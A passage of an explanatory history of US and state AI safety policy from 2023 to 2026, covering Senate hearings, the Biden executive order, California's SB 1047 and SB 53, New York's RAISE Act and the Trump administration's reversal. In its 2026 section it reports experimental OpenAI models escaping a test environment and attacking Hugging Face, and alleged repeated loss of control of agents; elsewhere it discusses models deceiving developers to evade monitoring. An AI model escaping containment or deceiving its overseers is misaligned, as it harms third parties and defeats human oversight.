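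Montgomery disagreed. IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses, and thought existing agencies could enforce most of them. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii replied that the same model can be used to write a joke or commit election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at uses would struggle to tell in advance which systems are dangerous. But she also could not imagine a licensing scheme for something so vast. Altman told her that existing models did not need one. He wanted licences for general AI, and admitted he did not know how far off that was.

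Ossoff asked where the line should fall. Altman said the easiest approach was to base it on the amount of computing power used in training, though the threshold would have to come down as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base it on what a model can do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create a new biological agent. That would fit the risk better, but a developer may not know what a model can do until after training it.

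Altman had an obvious interest in rules that OpenAI could afford to follow and a newcomer couldn't. But he told Peter Welch of Vermont that regulators should concentrate on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and leave room for small companies and open-source projects. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which a scheme keeps out small companies and changes nothing else. Blumenthal's doubts came from his career in law enforcement. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but if they lacked money and scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them".

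Hawley thought agencies usually ended up working for the industries they supervised, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. People can sue even if regulators are incompetent or beholden to industry, but a lawsuit requires a plaintiff who has already been harmed and a company able to pay, so this approach suits defamation or bad medical advice much better than a catastrophe.

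In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley put both ideas into one outline, the Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a licence, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks, report incidents and allow the body to audit it. People harmed by AI could sue, and Section 230 would not protect the developer. In July the same subcommittee had heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic warn that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

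The framework went further than any earlier proposal backed by senators from both parties, but it was an outline, not a bill, and the two senators did not introduce legislation together on testing advanced AI until 2025. Even their narrower proposal to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230 failed in December 2023, when Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent and Ted Cruz, who had chaired the 2016 hearing, objected.

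### The Biden order and its threshold

The White House moved faster than Congress because it could act alone. In July 2023 it obtained voluntary promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, to have models tested for dangers before release. On October 30 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which ran to more than a hundred typed pages and also covered discrimination, privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI. A Mission: Impossible film about a rogue AI may have added to his concern. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had watched it at Camp David and found plenty more to worry about.

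The order required frontier developers to do one important thing, which was to report to the government. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic, had to disclose its plans, how it protected the finished model from theft, and how the model performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, the best-known model of the day, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. The general threshold was roughly five times that, so it covered future systems, as Altman had suggested a licence should.

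The order, which was binding on federal agencies, defined the models of concern as ones that could help non-experts make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. Seven years earlier, in 2016, the White House had listed loss of control among the concerns that should have little impact on policy.

Congress had passed no statute about AI, so Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law that lets the president collect information from companies about industries that national defence depends on. Republicans and technology trade groups objected that Congress had written the law to keep factories supplied in an emergency, not to supervise software sold to the public. The administration's defenders could reply that the Commerce Department had long used the same power to survey industries,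 and that a model able to help design weapons plainly concerns national defence. No court had ruled on the question when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Even on a generous reading, the Act gave the government little more than information. If a company reported that its new model could help a novice make a virus, nothing in the order stopped the company from releasing it. Officials could try to persuade the company to wait, and they could have the new US AI Safety Institute study the problem. That was still more than the 2016 committee had achieved when it asked companies to keep the government informed. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun using the Act to compel reports from the most advanced developers.

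### Nine closed forums and a roadmap

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, controlled the Senate's schedule and wanted a broad AI law. He and three other senators, Democrat Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Republicans Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. Musk, Zuckerberg, Altman and Bill Gates came to the first one, along with union leaders and civil rights advocates. When Schumer asked who thought government should play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand. The agreement was limited, because the question didn't specify what that role should be.

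Schumer held the forums behind closed doors because he thought the guests would speak more freely and senators could learn without performing for cameras. Hawley called the first session a giant cocktail party for big tech, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, objected that the public could not hear what billionaires were telling its representatives. The public got written statements and the participants' own accounts, so it is hard to tell which arguments changed which senators' minds.

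On the morning of December 6, the eighth forum took up what Schumer's office called "doomsday scenarios". The guests included Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic and Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive. Bourgon asked senators for restrictions on the most advanced AI development, backed by international cooperation.

Schumer had also invited people who thought this was a mistake, including Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, and Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Ng argued in his written statement that he could see no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction. He wanted Congress to regulate applications and leave the underlying technology alone. On this view, an electric motor can go into a blender or a bomb, and the government should regulate the bomb rather than the motor. The comparison works less well for a model that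 can choose its own steps towards a goal, because nobody has to build the dangerous application separately.

Schumer's group published its roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024. The group's most concrete request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI research, a level that the 2021 commission on AI and national security had recommended. On catastrophic risk, it mainly asked Senate committees to work out when the government should require tests before a model's release, and to have experts define general AI and estimate its likelihood and dangers. It did not propose licensing frontier developers or placing duties on them, and it mostly left out the risk of extinction.

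The senators did not explain the omission, but it is unsurprising given how they worked. All four had to agree on every recommendation, and they left the writing of bills to the committees, none of which had jurisdiction over extinction risk. The previous June, Schumer had called innovation the group's "North Star". Eight of the nine forums were about other subjects, and the experts invited to the remaining one disagreed about whether a problem existed at all. A senator looking for a proposal that 60 colleagues could support would choose research funding. Civil society groups that cared mostly about discrimination and workers' rights were just as disappointed with the roadmap and published their own alternative.

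### What Romney and three colleagues proposed

A month before the roadmap, four other senators had sent Schumer's group a plan that dealt only with extreme risks. They were Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and independent Angus King of Maine. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Romney had been saying for months that the subject frightened him.

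Their framework covered general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, and very large models for work in biology, chemistry, cybersecurity or nuclear technology. Federal oversight would apply at three points. Sellers and renters of large amounts of AI hardware would report big purchases and check who their customers were. Developers would notify the government before a training run, build in safeguards and protect the model from theft. They would also need an evaluation and a licence before releasing a model, with tighter limits on who could use riskier models. The senators did not settle whether oversight should go to a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department or a council of several agencies.

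The plan went well beyond the Biden order because a regulator could have refused permission for a model. But it was narrower in the dangers it covered, which were biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks, all involving a human attacker. It left out loss of control, which the order had mentioned. This probably made the plan easier to defend, because a senator on the Armed Services Committee already knew what a biological weapon was and which officials worried about it, while a machine that deceives its makers was still mostly a theoretical concern in 2024. It also meant that a model that had shown signs of resisting shutdown could have been approved, as long as it didn't help people carry out any of the four kinds of attack.

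The four senators, joined by Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, turned the framework into a bill in December 2024. Romney was about to retire, the Congress had about two weeks left, and the bill lapsed without a vote.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many researchers thought senators were hearing too much about extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) complained that the one-sentence statement drew attention to possible long-term risks and away from demonstrable ones such as propaganda and bias. It argued that a risk could be "societal scale" without being existential, and that social media had already frayed society without suddenly killing anybody. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on a well-known critique of language models had made a similar criticism of the pause letter in March. They wanted regulators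 to deal with exploited workers, stolen data and concentrated power, and held that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds made companies look less responsible for their actions.

A practical version of this worry is that executives may like to discuss extinction because a rule against a future disaster costs them little today, while a rule about copyright or discrimination would cost them money immediately. A legislature also has a limited number of hearings and floor days, and any it spends on superintelligence can't go to other issues.

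Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of the claim in PNAS in 2025. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that either presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then rated how much various risks worried them. Those who read about catastrophe became more worried about it, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Every group was more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones.

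This is good evidence that the two worries don't compete in ordinary readers' minds, at least soon after they read a few headlines. It can't show whether the worries compete for a committee's time, because the participants weren't choosing between bills. The record of 2023 is a better guide to that, and it doesn't support the objection either. Senators at the May hearing spent nearly all their time on present harms, the Biden order had long passages on discrimination and workers, and the Senate devoted one of its nine forums to doomsday scenarios. Congress had also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law or rules for social media before anyone mentioned extinction at a hearing. Chris Coons of Delaware reminded the witnesses in May that Congress had done nothing on data privacy even though industry was asking for a law.

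Some remedies serve both camps. Independent testing, incident reports and access for outside researchers would expose a biased model as well as a dangerous one. Marcus wanted to address both kinds of harm. He signed the pause letter, though he told Hawley that he took it "spiritually, not literally", and he spent much of his testimony on defamation, medical errors and a chatbot's apparent part in a suicide. The camps disagree on measures like a computing threshold, which would do nothing for a person wrongly refused a loan by a small, cheap program.

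Harris tried to keep the camps together in a London speech on November 1, 2023, ahead of an international summit on AI safety. If an old man loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, she asked, "is that not existential for him?" She said that threats to all of humanity also demanded action. She was stretching the word "existential," but her speech described the administration's policy fairly accurately.

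### The objection to donor-funded advisers

In October 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that a network funded by a billionaire was paying for AI advisers across Washington. The money came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation through which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave most of their donations. The foundation had close ties to effective altruism and had long supported work on existential risk. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays the salaries of technology specialists on temporary assignment. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, including some in offices that were drafting AI policy.

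Critics told Politico that such people would draw lawmakers' attention to distant catastrophes. They also saw a commercial conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and Open Philanthropy had given $30 million to OpenAI when it was a small nonprofit. Both companies might gain from a licensing system that newcomers couldn't afford. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, worried that the fellows would help lock in the leading companies' advantage.

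Horizon answered that it had no policy agenda and chose fellows for their technical knowledge, and Open Philanthropy stressed that Horizon was independent. Outside funding for congressional staff was not new. The American Association for the Advancement of Science had placed scientists on Capitol Hill for fifty years, and Politico also reported in December that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to pay for the association's AI fellows in Senate offices. Because Congress had closed its technology office in 1995 and never rebuilt it at the old scale, senators who wanted an AI specialist on staff often had to accept one paid for by an outside organization.

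Politico's first investigation showed who funded the fellows and where they worked, but not that any fellow had changed a bill. Its strongest evidence came in a December report on the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND staff had advised on the Biden order, which contained reporting requirements like those RAND had recommended. RAND had influenced the order in the ordinary sense of the word. Whether that influence was undue depends partly on whether it was right to ask developers for their test results, and partly on disclosure, since readers of the order could not have known who had funded the advice behind it.

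By the summer of 2024, the network's spending had achieved little in Congress. The roadmap included none of the licensing that critics had feared, and the fellows were few compared with the industry's representatives. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, counted more than 450 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before.

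## 2024 and 2025, when California and New York tried to legislate

In February 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the first bill with a real chance of making frontier developers guard against disasters. California's Senate passed it 32–1 on May 21, six days after Schumer's group published a roadmap that put no duties on developers.

California's legislature lacks most of the obstacles that stop bills in Washington. It has no filibuster, and Democrats held large enough majorities in both chambers to pass bills without Republican votes. The state also had unusual power over AI companies. Brookings' *Can California fill the federal void on frontier AI regulation* pointed out that major developers are based there and that the state produces 14.5 percent of the country's economic output, so a company would find it hard to avoid California's rules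 by staying away. The main remaining obstacle was the governor, because the legislature hasn't overridden a veto in more than forty years.

### What SB 1047 demanded

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order, and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that spent over $10 million retraining someone else's covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, would have counted as a developer too. From 2027 a state agency would have reset the operation thresholds every year, but it couldn't have changed the $100 million minimum.

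The bill dealt with two kinds of "critical harms". The first was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model commits with little human supervision. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

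Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety plan describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. Before release, the developer would have had to test the model and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An independent auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior executive would have signed a statement about the developer's compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident. Reportable incidents included a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt.

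The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. If a developer broke the law and caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30 percent for later violations. A model trained from scratch had to cost at least $100 million to be covered, so those maximums started at $10 million and $30 million. The attorney general could also ask a court to award damages or order the developer to stop.

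The bill was already a compromise. In August 2024, after Anthropic and others criticised it, Wiener replaced a planned regulatory division with a nine-member board, removed criminal penalties for false statements, and stopped the state from seeking large penalties before any harm or imminent threat. The encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly on August 28 and 30–9 in the Senate the next day.

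### Who stood where

Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Musk, whose AI company would have had to obey it. Anthropic wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who represent parts of Silicon Valley, asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

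Their most substantial objection concerned open models. A developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that anyone can download and alter it. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford computer scientist, argued that developers couldn't be responsible for what strangers did with their models and would stop releasing them, which would hurt universities and small companies most. Wiener's amendments partly addressed this. They limited the shutdown duty to models that developers "directly control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They also made anyone who spent enough on retraining a model responsible for it.

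The duty of care was harder to reconcile with open release. Someone can strip the safeguards from an open model very cheaply, and the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against that. A developer whose model could help make a pandemic virus would probably have had to keep the weights private. Supporters wanted this result, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. In 2024 this restriction was still hypothetical. Meta trained its largest open model of that summer with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the bill's threshold.

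Opponents also said the bill would harm start-ups, but few start-ups spend $100 million on a single training run. Most build on other companies' models, so this objection mainly repeated the one about open models. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) said the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" and endangered the state's lead. Nobody can test that claim now, and neither side had more than estimates at the time.

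Lofgren thought the bill focused on hypothetical dangers at the expense of demonstrable ones such as misinformation and discrimination. She also objected that it required safety testing before anyone had settled how to do it. Wiener replied that he was turning promises the large companies had already made into law, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. This was a good answer to the charge that the tests were impossible, but it understated the change, because the companies had promised to test their models without agreeing that a court could decide whether they had been careful enough.

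The last objection was that one state shouldn't set policy for the whole country. Thierer made this argument to a House subcommittee in 2025 (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). He argued that states are supposed to test different rules, but when one or two large states regulate a national market, every company has to follow the most aggressive rule. Frazier, a law scholar, added in House testimony that the Constitution's Commerce Clause limits state laws like these more than people assume. The Supreme Court had weakened that argument in 2023, when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. Thierer's political point is stronger, since Wiener chose a state that could influence developers everywhere. Its weakness in 2024 was that Congress had no federal rule to offer instead of state law.

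### Newsom's reasons, and the text of the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, but accepted much of the sponsors' case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he agreed that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", called for enforceable consequences, and rejected the claim that California had no role. He treated the risk as real, which officials in 2016 had not done.

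Newsom first objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was right that the bill left a gap. The agency could have lowered the computing threshold, but the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that cost $20 million to train from scratch. The obvious remedy was to cover more models, but Newsom also worried about holding back innovation. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

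His second objection was that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions". The bill did not distinguish between uses, but its central duty concerned only mass casualties and comparable disasters. Judging a system by its setting works well for a program that sorts job applicants but poorly for a general-purpose model, for the reason Senator Hirono had given IBM in 2023.

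Newsom also wanted rules that could adapt and that were based on evidence of what AI systems can do. The bill provided for yearly updates to its thresholds and required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, which Newsom praised in his message. Still, this was his best argument, because in 2024 there was no accepted standard for how much testing was enough. A developer could not have learned what "reasonable care" meant until the attorney general sued.

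According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom may also have had a reason that he left out of his veto message. At a technology conference twelve days before the veto, he said he worried about a chilling effect on open-source developers, but he did not mention them in the message.

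### From the expert report to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state design workable rules. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, was one of its three leaders. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), took no position on any bill. Under the motto "trust but verify", it recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to check those practices, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It also noted that evidence of the dangers had grown even in the three months since the first draft.

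Wiener began 2025 with a modest bill, SB 53, which protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. He then added the disclosure and reporting duties that the experts had recommended. A July version would also have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed that requirement in September. *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the result as putting parts of the report into law. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The Senate gave it final approval 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto.

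The table compares SB 1047 with the law in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations; the main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish and follow one, with tests and shutdown conditions | Publish and follow one that covers ten topics |
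| Reasonable care | Required, with a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Dropped |
| Shutdown ability | Required for models the developer controls | Dropped |
| Audits | Every year from 2026 | Dropped; developers describe how they use outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees and some contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on catastrophic risk |
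| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 makes voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published safety plan, or misleads the public about following it, can be fined even if nobody was harmed. But the developer writes the plan, and the law sets no minimum level of safety. It only lists topics the plan must cover, such as how the company decides that a model is dangerous. A company can also change a promise it no longer wants to keep, as long as it publishes the new plan and a justification within 30 days.

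Wiener also added a new requirement that large developers regularly send the state a summary of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. This matters because a company may run its most capable system in-house for months before the public hears of it.

The least noticed change may be the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives it to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered many more near misses. Aviation regulators collect such reports because near misses are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

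### New York's RAISE Act, before and after the governor

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, by votes of 58–1 in the Senate and 119–22 in the Assembly. Its sponsors were Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the bill, SB 53 and a Michigan proposal as part of a move from liability towards transparency that was partly a response to the fight over SB 1047.

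The version the legislature passed was still stricter than SB 53. It barred a large developer from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers had 72 hours to report incidents, including near misses much like those SB 1047 covered. Penalties reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

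Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the sponsors agreed to rewrite it, and the legislature passed the changes in 2026. The rewritten law takes most of its definitions from SB 53 and does not ban the release of dangerous models. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original amounts, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A loss of control now counts as a reportable incident of its own only if somebody dies or is hurt, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains.

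Some of the changes made the act stricter. The threshold for a catastrophe is now more than 50 people, as in California, and large developers must register with a new state office. The act also kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, which is much shorter than California's usual 15 days. The public can't request the reports in either state.

### Had liability become unacceptable, or had industry emptied the laws?

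One explanation for these outcomes is that transparency had become politically acceptable but liability had not. Support for disclosure is broad. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around published safety plans. The American Enterprise Institute usually favours lighter regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

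The votes don't fit this explanation well. Both legislatures approved the stronger bills by wide margins, so most state legislators plainly found a duty to avoid unreasonable risk acceptable, but the two governors did not. A governor has more reason than a single legislator to fear that a large employer will leave or blame the state for lost investment, and companies can concentrate their lobbying on one office. Legislators may also find it easier to vote for a strict bill when they expect the governor to soften it, so the margins probably overstate how strongly they supported it.

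The other explanation is that industry removed most of the substance from the laws. SB 53's own findings partly support this, since according to them the major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. By June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI was proposing to write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. That suggests the laws did not seriously constrain OpenAI, since companies seldom ask Congress to copy rules that do.

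But that company also gains a single national rule and protection from stricter states, so its proposal doesn't prove that the laws are empty. Industry also resisted SB 53. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the bill's signing as the end of a years-long lobbying battle and says the law immediately became a target in Washington. The laws also bind future developers that might have preferred to publish nothing. They lost the provisions that would have let a state stop a release or punish carelessness, but "emptied" is too strong because the reporting rules and whistleblower protections can still give officials information that companies would rather keep to themselves.

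### The laws in 2026

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its first serious test came in July, when experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

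In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies, and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. The complaint's title page cites California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53, the law written for frontier AI.

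The text of SB 53 suggests why. A fine of $1 million is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the law's penalty section doesn't let the attorney general ask a court to change how a developer tests its models, which the other two laws allow. It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack, since nobody is known to have been hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report within 72 hours if the models were large enough. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the unfair-competition law lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. As of early December 2026, California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 itself.

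New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* that the state's new AI office made its first full-time hire only in September. Hochul said then that the state might also require an AI "kill switch", much like the shutdown requirement that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. The office opened its registration portal on November 10.

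Both laws may already fail to cover many of the models they were written for. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), says the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. A developer that has trained even one larger model is still subject to the law, but it doesn't have to publish risk assessments or report incidents for its smaller models. Newsom's 2024 warning about smaller models therefore applies to the law he signed. SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the computing threshold, though not the $100 million minimum. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend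 any changes to the definition by January 1, 2027, and the legislature would then have to pass them.

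## 2025 to spring 2026, when Washington put the race with China first

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office. The repeal was one item, paragraph (ggg), in an order that cancelled dozens of Biden's policies, according to the US Code notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Biden's order had required developers to share safety-test results with the government, as Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) describes. The repeal ended that requirement after less than fifteen months, and Trump did not replace it.

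Three days later he signed his own order. The White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything done under Biden's order that obstructed this policy, and gave them 180 days to write an action plan. It warned of ideological bias in AI systems but did not mention accidents, misuse or loss of control.

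Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to foreign leaders in Paris on February 11, at a successor to the 2023 summit on AI safety. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to Roll Call's transcript, *Remarks* (2025). More than 60 nations signed a joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported.

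*Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quotes Vance's caveat that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". His more serious argument was that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, leaders should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent. Gary Marcus had given senators the same warning about regulatory capture in 2023, while arguing for a regulator. The risk of capture is a good reason to read a company's proposal closely, but a rule that helps OpenAI can still prevent a disaster. Three months after Vance's remarks, OpenAI was no longer asking for a licence.

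### Altman's testimony in 2023 and 2025

Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the full Senate Commerce Committee, held a hearing on AI on May 8, 2025. According to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), he asked whether America would choose the light regulation under which the internet grew or "the command and control policies of Europe". He distrusted even guidance documents, which he called a wolf in sheep's clothing. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that with these witnesses in charge he would worry less about Terminator and Skynet.

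Cruz asked how harmful a "heavy handed prior approval" process would be, and Sam Altman said it would be "disastrous". Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) contrasted this answer with the licensing he had endorsed two years earlier.

| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license work above a certain scale of capabilities, and be able to take the licence away | Prior approval on European lines would be "disastrous" |
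| Safety standards | Models should have to pass specific tests before release | Government should not set standards too early, but could adopt them once industry has worked them out |
| Outside checks | Independent audits should be compulsory | Outside testers are a critical part of OpenAI's own process |
| State laws | Not a main subject of the hearing | Fifty sets of rules would be "quite bad"; one light federal framework would be fine |

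Altman's position did change, although his two answers are not direct opposites. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the 2023 hearing, Altman tells Senator Hirono that he wants licences for future systems approaching general AI, not for the models that existed then. Cruz's question in 2025 was about heavy-handed regulation in general. Altman could have repeated his distinction and asked for a narrow licence, but he did not, even though the systems that had worried him were two years closer. He did tell Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, that self-regulation was not enough, but added that he had grown more afraid of excessive rules as he learned more about how the world works.

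Schatz said he knew of nobody on the committee, even among Democrats, who was proposing European-style preapproval. One senator in the room, Jerry Moran of Kansas, had backed a federal licence the year before by signing Mitt Romney's plan. Preapproval is also a poor description of Europe's rules. The EU's AI Act makes developers of the largest general-purpose models assess and reduce risks, but it does not require them to get a licence before release. Cruz also wrongly told the witnesses that California's SB 1047 had been "overwhelmingly defeated". Both chambers had passed it by wide margins, and the governor had vetoed it.

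### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute* describes it as one of the only federal offices dedicated to overseeing AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before release. That autumn, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested models from both companies.

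These agreements were voluntary, and no statute established the institute. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had written a bill with the Republican Todd Young to give the institute a legal basis. At the 2025 hearing she said the committee had approved seven AI bills the year before, including theirs, and that all seven stalled in the lame-duck session. Without a statute, the new administration could do as it liked with the institute.

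The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Later that month, the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. Federal workers on probation have few protections, and they made up much of the institute's staff because it was barely a year old. NIST seems to have dismissed far fewer people in the end, and it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute. The uncertainty alone could have led staff to leave, because people who know how to test a frontier model can earn much more at the companies that build them.

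On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The statement also lists CAISI's tasks, many of which resembled the old institute's work. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, run unclassified evaluations, and help industry write voluntary standards. It was also to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI systems and represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

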